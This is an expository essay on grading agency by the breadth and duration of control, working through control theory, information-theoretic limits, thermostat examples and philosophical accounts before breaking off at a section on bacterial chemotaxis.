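# Measuring agency in AI systems: breadth and duration of control, from thermostats to long-running agents

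## What is graded: control loops, breadth and duration

Agency is the capacity to act toward goals. Philosophers, biologists and engineers apply the word to people, animals, cells, robots and computer programs, but they disagree about what else agency requires, such as beliefs, reasons, a body or the need to keep oneself alive. One family of accounts takes its terms from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with holding a quantity steady or steering it to a target. On these accounts, an agent is a system that senses part of its surroundings and acts to bring about or maintain some state despite disturbances. A thermostat does this for the temperature of one room, while a farmer does it for soil, stock, machinery and debts over forty years, so if both are agents, they are agents to different degrees.

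Much of the difference between a thermostat and a long-running agent is in the breadth and duration of their control. Breadth is the range of variables a system senses and the range it can change. The two ranges need separate counts because most systems sense more than they can change. Duration is how long a system keeps a variable on target, or keeps pursuing a goal, without outside correction.

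### The control loop

A driver keeping a car in its lane on a motorway watches how far the car is from the middle of the lane, compares that distance with the target of zero, turns the wheel to reduce the difference, and looks again. This cycle is a control loop. The distance from the middle is the controlled variable, the quantity kept near a target despite other influences. Zero is the set point. Crosswinds, ruts and a sloping road surface are disturbances, a term for all influences on the controlled variable other than the driver's own steering. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) divide the loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention. Each part can fail by itself. For example, the windscreen can fog up, the driver can hesitate, or the steering column can come loose.

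The simplest rule for closing the loop makes the correction proportional to the error. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) writes it as

u(t) = K(r(t) − y(t)),

where y is the measured value at time t, r the target, u the correction and K the gain, which fixes how strongly the system responds to an error of a given size. With a gain of five degrees of wheel per metre, a car 40 centimetres left of the middle gets a two-degree turn to the right. This is negative feedback, since the correction opposes the error. Positive feedback adds to the error and would take the car off the road.

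A driver who followed only that rule would weave. Turning the wheel changes the car's position only by changing its heading, so the car is still pointing across the lane when it reaches the middle. Real drivers straighten up before they get there, which means they sense heading as well as distance.

In open-loop action, the result of an action does not feed back into what the system does next. A driver who had memorised every bend could in principle steer blindfolded, but the first gust of wind would push the car off course. With feedback, the driver can correct for wind, camber or a soft tyre in the same way, without having foreseen or identified the cause. However, Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from 1950s cybernetics, holds that a regulator with fewer possible states than its environment cannot neutralise every disturbance. On black ice, for example, no turn of the wheel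 brings the car back. Breadth matters to a control-theoretic account partly because a system with more ways to respond can hold its target against more disturbances.

### Purpose and prediction in 1943

The attempt to grade purpose by feedback began with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which classifies behaviour through successive divisions. It considers only what an object changes in its surroundings and what changes the object, leaving aside the object's internal organisation. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, unlike a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the object stands in some definite relation in time or space to another object or event. By this definition, a target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully, but a roulette wheel does not,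 nor does a clock, which is orderly but runs toward no final condition.

Rosenblueth and colleagues then divided purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal alter the action while it is under way. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for visual feedback to correct the strike, so the strike is purposeful without feedback. They divided behaviour with feedback again by whether it involves prediction. An amoeba follows the source of a stimulus and shows no sign of extrapolating the source's path, while a cat runs toward where the mouse is about to be. They called the cat's chase first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, since the thrower has to predict the stone's path as well as the target's, and using a sling or a bow requires still higher-order prediction.

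Of these steps, only the last is a scale rather than a yes-or-no distinction. Rosenblueth and colleagues tied the scale to sensing. Prediction requires a system to distinguish at least two coordinates, time and one direction in space, and more spatial coordinates make it more effective. A bloodhound on a trail senses only the intensity of a smell, which indicates distance, so they classed its trailing as non-predictive. They also supposed that the nervous system limits the order of prediction an animal can reach, and that a rat or a dog probably cannot reach the third or fourth, but they offered no experimental evidence. They conceded that the feature used for each division was chosen arbitrarily. One alternative they mentioned, without developing it, was the degrees of freedom of behaviour, which is close to what breadth of action means here.

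The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised the 1943 scheme in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. According to Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, he objected to the criteria for purpose, the definition of behaviour, the use of the word "correlation", and the statement that a system may reach a final condition. Lane-keeping also casts doubt on the idea of a final condition, because a driver succeeds for as long as the car stays in the lane and never reaches an end point. The 1943 scheme grades how far a system predicts, but not how long it keeps going.

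### Levin's light cone

In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, the biologist Michael Levin (2019) grades agents explicitly by time as well as space, comparing how far the states they work toward extend in each. He calls this extent a cognitive light cone, after the diagrams in relativity that show which events an observer can affect or learn of. He defines the cone's edge as the most distant set of events that a system can measure and tries to regulate.

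Levin draws each system as a shape on a diagram. The vertical axis is time, with memory below the present and anticipation above it, and the single horizontal axis stands for all three dimensions of space. A tick's shape is tiny because the tick senses and acts on what is next to it and has little memory. A dog's shape extends well into the past but only a short way into the future and outward in space. Levin writes that nobody can get a dog to care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks. Humans remember for about a century, anticipate decades ahead and sometimes try to change events across the planet.

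The scheme also applies to the cells within an animal. A healthy body cell exchanges electrical signals with its neighbours and helps to maintain an organ for decades, often longer than the cell lives. Levin describes cancer as a shrinking of the cone, in which the cell loses those signals and maintains only itself. Its time scale drops from decades to perhaps a year, after which it may have killed both the host and itself. He cites tadpole experiments in which changing the voltage of one group of cells turned genetically normal pigment cells metastatic. These experiments are evidence that electrical communication matters in cancer, but they do not test the cone as a measure.

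Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, clarified that distances on the diagram represent the size of the goals a system can represent and work toward, not how far it can sense or reach. Seeing a remote galaxy therefore does not enlarge an astronomer's cone. He also extended goals to spaces other than physical space. Barium makes the heads of certain flatworms burst, and the worms then grow new heads that tolerate it, having altered the activity of relatively few genes. Levin interprets this as the cells finding their way through a space of possible gene activity. It is unclear where such a goal belongs on the diagram's horizontal axis.

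Levin calls the metric semi-quantitative and gives no procedure for measuring it in his examples of the tick, the dog and the human. *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences* does calculate a value in a computer model of embryonic development, the farthest distance that a virtual cell can use as the set point for its next activity. This distance initially increased when the cells could pass stress signals to one another. A programmer can read the set points directly from a simulation, whereas a dog's set points would have to be inferred.

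How far the cone extends into the future is also different from the duration of control. A lorry driver may keep in lane for eight hours without ever looking more than ten seconds ahead, and a person may make a thirty-year savings plan but abandon it within a week.

### Counting breadth and duration

Several definitions combine sensing, acting and time. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) quotes Franklin and Graesser's 1996 definition, in which an agent is part of an environment that it senses and acts on over time, pursuing its own agenda and influencing what it will sense later. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) scores systems by level on similar properties, including environmental interaction and temporal coherence. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human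 Spoken Language* (2025) comes closest to an actual count. It proposes finding out how many degrees of freedom an animal or a person controls independently and, separately, how precise that control is in time and position and how well it resists disturbance.

Applied to agents in general, this means breadth of sensing is the number of quantities a system measures independently of one another, and breadth of action is the number it can adjust independently. Breadth of action can be counted at the controls or at the results, and the two counts can differ. A driver has two main controls, steering and speed, but by moving back and forth in an empty car park can bring the car to any position and heading, which makes three variables, two for position and one for heading. A measure therefore has to specify which count it uses.

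Time on target is a measure of control only while disturbances keep arriving. A parked car can stay in place for a year without anything controlling its position. Duration can instead be measured by counting the disturbances a system has corrected, or by dividing the time on target by the time the variable would take to drift out of bounds if control stopped. A car on a motorway leaves its lane within seconds if the driver lets go of the wheel, so an hour of lane-keeping is many hundreds of times the drift time. A ship in open water takes minutes to wander off course, so it gets a much lower figure for the same hour.

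Outside factors can also keep a system from doing all it could, as *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out. A driver stuck in a traffic jam, for example, is as skilled as before. Observed breadth and duration are therefore lower bounds on what a system can achieve, and a better estimate needs tests that deliberately vary the conditions.

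A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as one variable, because a raw count depends mostly on how someone chose to describe the situation. The lane-keeping driver senses one variable if we list "distance from the middle of the lane", but two if we list "distance to the left line" and "distance to the right line", even though in a lane of fixed width either distance gives the other. If a camera of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels replaces the driver's eyes, the list has over two million entries, nearly all of them used to work out the same distance. The same problem arises for action. The positions of a car's four wheels on a flat road take eight coordinates, but if the car is rigid, three are enough to give its position and heading.

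Counting only independent variables avoids double counting, but the count still depends on how we choose to describe the system. Two measurements, 0.37 and 0.52, can be combined into one number by alternating their digits, 0.3572, and recovered exactly, so "independent" needs a rule about which re-descriptions are fair. Mathematicians usually allow only those in which a small change in one description makes a small change in the other, which keeps the number of dimensions fixed. Under that rule, a knob with three positions still counts as much as a finely graded dial. Information measures partly avoid this problem by counting distinguishable states, in bits, instead of variables. The count also depends on where we choose to draw the system's boundary. The car's stability sensors are part of the agent if the agent is the driver plus the car, but part of its surroundings if the agent is the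 driver alone.

These problems don't affect comparisons by inclusion. If one car steers itself and another steers and brakes itself, and both have the same sensors and steer equally well, the second has greater breadth of action however anyone divides up the road. Comparison is harder when neither system's abilities include all of the other's, as with a tick and a chess program.

### What a count leaves out

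Much of the literature instead grades how systems arrive at their actions, which can differ even when breadth and duration are equal. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) poses the most direct challenge to grading by breadth and duration. It defines agency as a system's authority to change elements of its own control architecture while running: the parameters of its control rule, the choice between rules, the arrangement of the workflow, and the objectives. Acting under a fixed rule without outside intervention counts only as autonomy. A lane-keeping computer with a thousand sensors and a fixed rule would have no agency under this definition, even if it ran for ten years.

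*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* grades how a system generates its actions, how well it represents what actions lead to, and how it adapts. The philosopher Leonard Dung gives the fullest treatment in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, where he describes each system by a profile on five dimensions without adding them into one number.

| Dimension | Minimal level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeks or maintains certain states in many situations, despite perturbation | Computes the expected value of possible actions from what each would lead to and how good that would be |
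| Autonomy | Starts its own behaviour | Relies on learning more than on built-in knowledge, and can develop goals that no designer gave it |
| Efficacy | Acts on a physical or virtual environment while a human supervises and corrects | Acts on the physical world to reach its goals without human help or monitoring |
| Planning | Has learned that some outcomes are worth reaching for what they make possible later | Produces coherent plans over long periods |
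| Intentionality | Acts for reasons: has beliefs, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them | No separate level |

The high level of goal-directedness contrasts with habit. A driver who takes the usual exit on a day when the office is closed is acting on the learned value of the turn itself, regardless of whether arriving is worthwhile. Psychologists test animals for habit by making a reward unappealing and watching whether the animal keeps working for it. Dung sets a much lower bar for having a goal at all. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he ascribes a goal to a system wherever doing so helps to predict, understand or control its behavior. A pocket calculator fails even this test because there is no state it keeps seeking out.

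Breadth and duration fit this profile badly. Efficacy concerns action, but it measures the degree to which a human stands between the system and the world, not how much the system can change. A person with locked-in syndrome, able to communicate only by eye movements, scores low on it and high on everything else. Planning concerns how far ahead a system looks, which the lorry driver's eight hours do not show. Breadth of sensing has no dimension of its own, though Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give it at least a partial one. The first of their seven capacities is the capacity to detect and represent the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it. The other six are goals, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. They too prefer profiles to a ranking.

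Dung allows the unqualified claim that A has higher agency than B exactly when A at least equals B on every dimension and exceeds B on at least one. This is again comparison by inclusion, applied to capacities instead of variables, and it leaves many pairs unranked.

### Threshold and degree

A graded account measures how much agency a system has, while a threshold account sets a condition that a system must meet to have any. The two are compatible, and Dung's account combines them. It requires minimal goal-directedness, without which the other dimensions stay at zero. A robot that picks its movements at random is therefore not an agent, even though it starts its own behaviour and moves real objects. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) likewise applies an "agenthood minimum" before placing a system.

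Some definitions of agency set a much higher threshold than others. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reserves the word for systems that model the world, compare the consequences of alternative actions and select the one that best advances their goals. It gives this definition because its subject is the agency that people show in everyday deliberation. It does not address what makes a cell "agent-like" in some looser sense, so it does not refute Levin, who is writing about cells.

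Levin rejects any sharp line. He argues that engineers can now build hybrids of living tissue and machinery in any proportion, and that nobody can name the percentage of living cells at which true preferences begin. This is a good argument against a precise boundary in that series, but a weaker one against every distinction, since day and night differ even though no particular minute separates them. Levin draws a distinction of his own in practice. He declines to ascribe knowledge to a vacuum flask because thermodynamics already explains everything it does. *Mind Everywhere*, a later statement of his framework, still requires even the lowest forms of intelligence to show persistence (holding to a goal under disturbance) and plasticity (reaching it from different starting points).

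The minimum requirement for agency determines how much we need breadth and duration of control to tell agents apart. If a loop that corrects errors is enough, nearly every regulator that engineers have built is an agent, and we must distinguish them mainly by breadth and duration. If a system must also compare the outcomes of actions it has not taken, most of those regulators are not agents, no matter how many variables they hold steady or for how long.

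## A thermostat: one sensed variable and one heater

A room thermostat has about the least breadth a control loop can have. It senses one variable, the air temperature around it, and changes one, the output of a heater, to keep the room near a set point that someone else chose. Because the loop has so few parts, we can calculate exactly how well it controls the room, and the calculation shows two properties that counting variables would not.

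### Strength and limit

Suppose a room loses 100 watts (W) of heat for every degree Celsius it is warmer than the air outside. When it is 11 °C outside, a heater running at a steady 1,000 W keeps the room at 21 °C. If the outside temperature then falls by 10 °C and the heater stays at 1,000 W, the room's temperature also falls by 10 °C and settles at 11 °C.

A proportional thermostat adds power according to the size of the error, for example 900 W for each degree below 21 °C. The room now falls by only 1 °C. At 20 °C the thermostat adds 900 W, and the total of 1,900 W matches the heat lost across a difference of 19 degrees. The error cannot reach zero, because the extra power would then be zero too. If L is the heat loss per degree and K is the gain, the power added per degree of error, then the fraction of the disturbance that remains is L/(L + K), here 100/1,000 or one tenth. A gain of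 9,900 W per degree would leave one hundredth. But sensors and heaters take time to warm up, and a strong response to an out-of-date reading makes the room swing above and below its target.

Integral action removes the remaining error by adding up the error over time and setting the heater's output according to the total. While the room is below 21 °C, the total and the heater's output both keep growing. The output stops changing only when the error is zero, and by then the total accounts for all of the missing 1,000 W.

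The heater's maximum output limits what any control rule can achieve. A 3 kW heater can keep the room at most 30 degrees warmer than the outside, so it can hold 21 °C only when the outside temperature is −9 °C or higher.

| Outside temperature | Room with constant 1,000 W | Room with proportional control | Room with integral action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 °C | 21 °C | 21 °C | 21 °C |
| 1 °C | 11 °C | 20 °C | 21 °C |
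| −9 °C | 1 °C | 19 °C | 21 °C |
| −19 °C | −9 °C | 11 °C | 11 °C |

At −19 °C both thermostats run the heater at full power and do equally badly. Control therefore has a strength (the share of a disturbance that the system cancels) and a limit (the largest disturbance it can handle). A 1 kW heater with the same thermostat has the same breadth as a 3 kW one, but it can keep the room at 21 °C only if it is at least 11 °C outside. The limit can also differ by direction. When it is 30 °C outside, the thermostat can only switch the heater off, because it has no way to cool the room.

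Many household thermostats switch the heater on and off. Suppose that ours switches on at 20.5 °C and off at 21.5 °C, and that warming the room and its contents by one degree takes one million joules. When it is 1 °C outside, the 3 kW heater takes about 17 minutes to warm the room from the lower temperature to the upper one, and the room takes about 8 minutes to cool again. The heater therefore runs two-thirds of the time and averages the required 2,000 W. Without control, the room would drift out of bounds in about 8 minutes, so a day on target lasts about 170 drift times, fewer than an hour of keeping a car in its lane.

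### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The heater's limit is a simple case of the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of different states something can be in. W. Ross Ashby, the British cyberneticist who formulated the law, shortened it to "only variety can destroy variety", as quoted by the Cybernetics Society.

We can check the law in the same room. Suppose the heater has four settings, 0, 1, 2 and 3 kW, and each extra kilowatt warms the room by 10 °C. Suppose also that the outside temperature takes eight values, five degrees apart, from −9 °C to 26 °C. At any one setting, different outside temperatures produce different room temperatures, so a given room temperature can result from at most four of the eight outside temperatures, one for each setting. With eight disturbances and four responses, a thermostat can therefore at best limit the room to two temperatures (8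 ÷ 4), for example 21 °C and 26 °C.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* gives a version of the law in bits. The uncertainty left in the outcome is at least the uncertainty of the environment minus the capacity of the channel that carries the corrective signals. The wire, rather than the heater, may therefore limit control. If the thermostat can send only "on" and "off", a heater with a thousand settings is no better than one with two.

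A regulator can have more variety than the law requires and still fail. A heater with a thousand fine settings between 0 and 3 kW has plenty of variety, but none of its settings provides enough heat at −19 °C. Chin and colleagues illustrate the law with a heater too weak for a blizzard. They distinguish intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do in operation, and argue that effective variety has to match the environment. For example, if an installer has capped the 3 kW heater at 2 kW, the third kilowatt doesn't help. Insulation reduces how much the weather affects the room, and so how much the thermostat has to do.

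### Does a regulator need a model?

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) extends the analysis from how many responses a regulator has to how it chooses among them. In its set-up, a disturbance acts on a system, a regulator responds, and the system and the response together determine an outcome. One of its examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant, where the bird's angle, the wind and the hunter's posture vary and the outcome is a hit or a miss. The paper defines successful regulation as minimizing the entropy of the outcomes, which is the average uncertainty about which one will occur.

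Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the most successful regulators gives one fixed response to each state of the system. Suppose a thermostat sometimes responds to one state of the room in a way that leads to 20 °C and sometimes in a way that leads to 21 °C. Making one response more likely and the other less likely can make the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which lowers its entropy, so the thermostat was not among the most successful. One of the most successful thermostats may still use several responses to the same state if they all have the same outcome, but it can drop all except one without doing any worse. It then has a mapping from states to responses, and they count a regulator with such a mapping as a model of the system.

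The theorem is weaker than its title. Conant and Ashby noted that other regulators may do equally well without being models, though they called those regulators unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the word "every" in the title is therefore unjustified. The theorem also uses "model" in a very weak sense. An on-off thermostat maps all temperatures below 21 °C to "on" and all higher ones to "off". This mapping contains nothing about walls, weather, or what the room would do if the heater failed. Low entropy also does not mean success in the everyday sense, since the temperature of a room stuck at 5 °C has zero entropy.

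Some writers have treated the theorem as evidence that machines can be conscious. They argue that effective regulation requires an inner model and that an inner model is enough for experience. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) replies that a thermostat has a model in the theorem's sense, yet nobody concludes that it is conscious.

Control engineers have a more exact result, the internal model principle. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains, a controller that perfectly cancels a given class of disturbances must, under suitable conditions, contain a copy of the process that generates them. An integrator, which keeps a running total of the error, is an example. Its total stays constant when the error is zero, so it can reproduce a constant disturbance, such as a lasting drop in outside temperature. A single integrator cannot fully cancel a steady fall in temperature. If the outside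 temperature drops by one degree every hour, the room needs another 100 W of heating every hour. An integrator that adds 200 W per hour for each degree of error keeps up only if the room stays half a degree too cold. Removing that error takes a second integrator, which lets the controller reproduce a steady change.

Conant and Ashby also compared regulation by error with regulation by cause. A cow has a centre in its brain that generates heat when its blood cools, but in a stream of icy air the skin senses the cold first, and the blood temperature rises without an initial fall. Regulation by error always leaves some variation, because the correction starts only after something has gone wrong. Even with integral action, the room cools a little before the heater compensates. A thermostat with a second sensor outdoors could raise the heat as soon as the weather got colder, but it would still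 need the indoor sensor, because the outdoor one can't detect an open window.

### How much one bit of sensing can add

Sensing has a maximum value that we can calculate. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, published in 2000, compared open-loop control with closed-loop control, which uses feedback. They proved that

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C),

where ΔH is the amount by which control reduces the system's entropy and I(X;C) is the information, in bits, that the controller C has about the system's initial state X. The open-loop term is the most that control can achieve without sensing. Each bit sensed can thus remove at most one further bit of uncertainty.

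The simplest example is a system that is in state 0 or state 1 with equal probability, and a controller that can leave the state alone or flip it. Without sensing, flipping leaves the state just as uncertain. A controller that reads the state can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the system always ends in state 0 and one bit of sensing removes one bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, a reading carries only 0.53 bits of information about the state, and the controller removes the same amount of uncertainty.

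Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* applies the bound to proportional controllers. Suppose a room's temperature may be anywhere within a range of 8 °C, and the sensor registers only which one-degree interval it is in. The reading carries three bits, and a controller that shifts the temperature by the indicated error narrows the range to 1 °C, which is the most that three bits allow. With a noisy sensor, full correction can waste information. If the noise varies as much as the temperature does, correcting by the full reading replaces the room's variation with the sensor's. Correcting by half the reading halves the variance, which uses all of the reading's half-bit of information.

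The bound helps with the problem of counting sensors because it includes only information about the state the system controls. A camera gives a thermostat millions of extra readings, but they don't count toward the bound unless the picture reveals something about the temperature. The bound does not show whether the temperature is right. Some regulation also needs no sensing. A room with constant heating settles at the same temperature whether it started warm or cold, which reduces entropy without any measurement.

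*Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to control that continues over time. It proved that the controller must receive information at least as fast as the system's entropy would grow at the moment control stopped. This rate is an information-based counterpart of drift time. The bound gives a useful figure for a stable system such as a room. The older data rate theorem does not, because it sets a minimum only for unstable systems, which move further and further from their target when left alone.

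One of their examples is a noisy bit that flips by itself at an average rate γ while a controller tries to keep it at 0. To keep it there for a fraction ρ of the time, the controller needs at least

(2ρ − 1) γ log₂(ρ/(1 − ρ))

bits per unit of time. If the bit flips once an hour on average, keeping it at 0 for 90% of the time takes at least 2.5 bits an hour, and 99% takes at least 6.5. Leighton and colleagues found that the controller which needs the least information occasionally flips the bit the wrong way. A controller that never did so would need more information to achieve the same 90%.

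### Powers's test for a controlled variable

A room may stay at 21 °C because it has a thermostat, or because its walls are thick and the weather is mild. William Powers, who began applying engineering control theory to living things in the 1950s, devised a test that can distinguish these cases. The tester guesses which variable a system controls, gently disturbs that variable, and works out how much it would change if nothing resisted. If the system adjusts its action to cancel most of the expected change, the guess is probably right.

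We could test this by running a 500 W fan heater in our room. Without control, the room would warm by 5 °C. With the proportional thermostat, it warms by only half a degree, because the thermostat cuts its own heater by 450 W. The tester should check that cut as well as the temperature, since a heavy stone wall also slows temperature changes without any control loop. Repeating the test with the sensor covered gives further evidence, because the thermostat should then stop counteracting the added heat.

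Further disturbances narrow down which variable the system controls. If we shine a hot lamp on the thermostat, the heater shuts off and the rest of the room gets cold. So the system controls the temperature at the sensor, not the temperature of the room. Powers concluded from cases like this that control systems in general hold their input steady and vary their output as much as the disturbances require.

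The disturbance must be small because a large one can overwhelm a working thermostat. When it is −9 °C outside, the 3 kW heater is already at full power, so opening a window would cool the room as if there were no thermostat.

Powers applied the same reasoning to people. In one task, a person keeps a cursor on a moving target with a mouse. A model that moves the cursor at a speed proportional to its distance from the target reproduces the person's movements to within about 4% of their range. This is integral action again, since the error determines how fast the output changes. The match is evidence that the person is controlling the distance between cursor and target. It doesn't rule out that the person is also doing something more sophisticated, since the rule can't explain why someone would agree to take part in the experiment.

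### Whether a thermostat is an agent

A thermostat passes Powers's test for one variable. On an account that requires only error correction, this makes it an agent, though a very narrow one. The psychologist Michael Tomasello also has this kind of feedback in mind when he contrasts thermostats with language models. Other accounts require beliefs, and the computer scientist John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that thermostats can have those too. He ascribed three beliefs to a simple thermostat (that the room is too cold, too hot or all right) and the goal that the room should be all right. McCarthy accepted that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, but he chose it because its simplicity makes clear what ascribing a belief involves. This is useful practice for ascribing beliefs to machines too complicated to understand from their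 wiring.

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle argued that a theory that attributes beliefs to both people and thermostats fails to explain what is distinctive about minds, because the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not. His objection doesn't affect the more modest view that thermostats act toward goals, unless agency requires a mind.

Daniel Dennett, the philosopher whose test for goals Dung adopts, took a position between the two. In his essay *True Believers*, he observed that a simple thermostat's supposed beliefs are hardly about temperature. If we connect the same switch to a float in a water tank, its states will concern the water level instead. He then imagined giving the device, step by step, an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it the room is cold, and enough geography to conclude that a house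 in Winnipeg in December probably needs heating. Each addition leaves fewer other places where the device could work unaltered, so its states become more definitely about this house and its heating. Dennett held that real representation does not begin at any single step.

Most of Dennett's additions increase breadth of sensing. His argument therefore implies that breadth helps determine what a system's states are about, as well as helping the system resist more disturbances. Raising the heater's power from 3 to 10 kW would extend the limit of control but wouldn't help determine what the thermostat's states are about.

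Virgo and colleagues turned part of Dennett's approach into mathematics. An observer first chooses a set of good conditions, such as a room between 19 °C and 25 °C. The observer then finds combinations of thermostat state and room state from which the system always stays within those conditions. The observer credits the thermostat with believing that the room is in one of the states paired with the thermostat's current state. They proved that these beliefs always change consistently with what the thermostat senses, so an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment.

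The result covers even a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call this kind of model trivial. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. An on-off thermostat is only slightly less limited than the doorstop, since its two states allow at most two beliefs. The theorem therefore shows that ascribing beliefs is always possible, but it doesn't establish when doing so is useful. It also makes the ascription partly the observer's choice, although the patterns that allow it are real features of the system.

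Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, who proposed criteria for artificial agents in 2004, avoided beliefs altogether. They required three properties:

- interactivity: the system and its environment act on each other
- autonomy: the system can change its own state without an outside event directly causing the change
- adaptability: the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state

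A plain on-off thermostat is clearly interactive. It has little autonomy because its state follows the temperature, though a night-time timer would give it some. Whether a thermostat is adaptable depends on which variables the observer considers, a choice that Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction. For example, at a reading of 20 °C, the thermostat with integral action may deliver 1,500 W in the afternoon and 2,500 W in the evening. An observer who records only temperature and power will think its rule has changed, but one who also records the accumulated temperature error will find that the rule is the same.

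### Three classes of information processing

Brett Kagan, Brian Earp, Julian Savulescu and colleagues try to remove this dependence on the observer in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They argue that judging agency by outward behaviour confuses a system that imitates agency with one that has it. They add that agency could not be an objective feature of a system if it depended on a frame of reference. They therefore classify systems by how they transform input I into output R, with ε representing random noise.

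| Class | Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| I | R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t) | No memory. The multiplier α may vary over time but does not depend on the input, so apart from noise an observer could work out the input from the output |
| II | R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t) | A fixed rule T, which may use memory of past inputs and may lose information |
| III | Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, with Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ) | The rule T itself changes, according to G, with the system's own past output |

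Kagan and colleagues propose that Class III is necessary but not sufficient for agency. Kagan works for Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company that builds computing devices from living nerve cells. The framework puts biological neural networks in the highest class, and Kagan and colleagues recommend it for assessing nerve cell cultures.

The simulations covered one system of each class. The Class I system was a "thermostatic switch" that alternates between two multipliers. The Class II system was an ideal memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. The Class III system was a memristor that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity and baseline according to averages of its recent activity. Each system's output was plotted against its input as the input rose and fell regularly. The switch produced two straight lines. The ideal memristor traced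 the same loop repeatedly, a sign of memory, while the adaptive one traced a loop that gradually shifted.

Two further measurements gave the same ordering. When the input sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, the adaptive memristor's sensitivity rose after about 30 seconds, while the ideal memristor's settled at a constant value. The delay between input and output was zero for the switch and constant for the ideal memristor, and it grew steadily for the adaptive one. The simulations show that these measurements can distinguish three systems whose equations are known. They don't test whether the measurements can classify an unfamiliar system, or whether agency requires Class III.

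Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" under Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" under Class II, but these are the same kind of device, since bang-bang control is the engineering term for switching fully on and off. By their own definitions, a real on-off thermostat doesn't belong in Class I, because you can't tell from "heater on" whether the room is at 20 °C or 5 °C. If it switches on at 20.5 °C and off at 21.5 °C, it also has memory, since at 21 °C the heater may be on or off depending on what happened before. The simulated switch lacks these features only because it switches on a fixed timetable and ignores its input. It has no feedback, so it is not a thermostat in the control-theoretic sense.

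The double listing shows that the test classifies a mathematical description, and that one device can have several. The boundary between Class II and Class III has the same weakness. Kagan and colleagues note that the ideal memristor's response seems to change over time, but they put it in Class II because its changing internal state follows fixed equations. They put the adaptive memristor in Class III, but its sensitivity and baseline also follow fixed equations, so it becomes a Class II system if we count them as part of its state. They also place artificial recurrent neural networks in Class III, although a trained network of this kind has memory and fixed weights, which fits their description of Class II. The slow adjustments to the adaptive memristor's sensitivity and baseline could mark a real difference in time scale, but the test would then need to specify how slow a change must be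 to count as a change of rule.

The classes also don't measure control. None of the three simulated systems affects its own input, so the adaptive memristor meets the proposed condition for agency without holding anything steady. If a manufacturer gives a thermostat a program that learns how quickly a house warms up and adjusts the gain to suit, the thermostat moves up to Class III, but its breadth of control stays the same because it still has one sensed variable and one heater.

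## A bacterium: a narrow regulator that keeps itself alive

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) finds food with a control loop much like that of a thermostat with integral action. The loop is narrow because the cell's receptors detect only a few kinds of chemical and the cell can adjust only how often it changes direction. Many theorists nevertheless count the bacterium, but not the thermostat, as an agent. They do so because a bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself to exist, and finding food is part of how it does that, while a thermostat stays the same whether the room is warm or cold.

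### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. When they all turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line, which biologists call a run. When some of them turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, which points it in a roughly random direction. A run lasts about one second on average and a tumble about a tenth of a second.

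The cell moves toward food by tumbling less often while the concentration of food is rising, because it cannot steer. Suppose that it swims along a line at 20 micrometres per second, and that its runs last an average of 1.5 seconds toward the food and 1 second away from it. The runs then average 30 micrometres toward the food and 20 away from it, so if half go each way, the cell gains an average of 5 micrometres per run. If each tumble takes a tenth of a second, the cell approaches the food at about 3.7 micrometres per second, less than a fifth of its swimming speed. This way of moving toward a chemical, called chemotaxis, is inefficient, but the cell has to adjust only one quantity, the chance of a tumble.

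The cell is only about two micrometres long, so the concentrations at its two ends are usually too similar to tell apart. Instead it responds to change over time, comparing the concentration during the last second or so with that during the three seconds or so before. A longer memory would average out more of the random variation in how many molecules reach the receptors. But collisions with water molecules keep turning the cell, and within about ten seconds it has lost its original heading, so older readings carry little information about its current direction.

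### Adaptation as integral action

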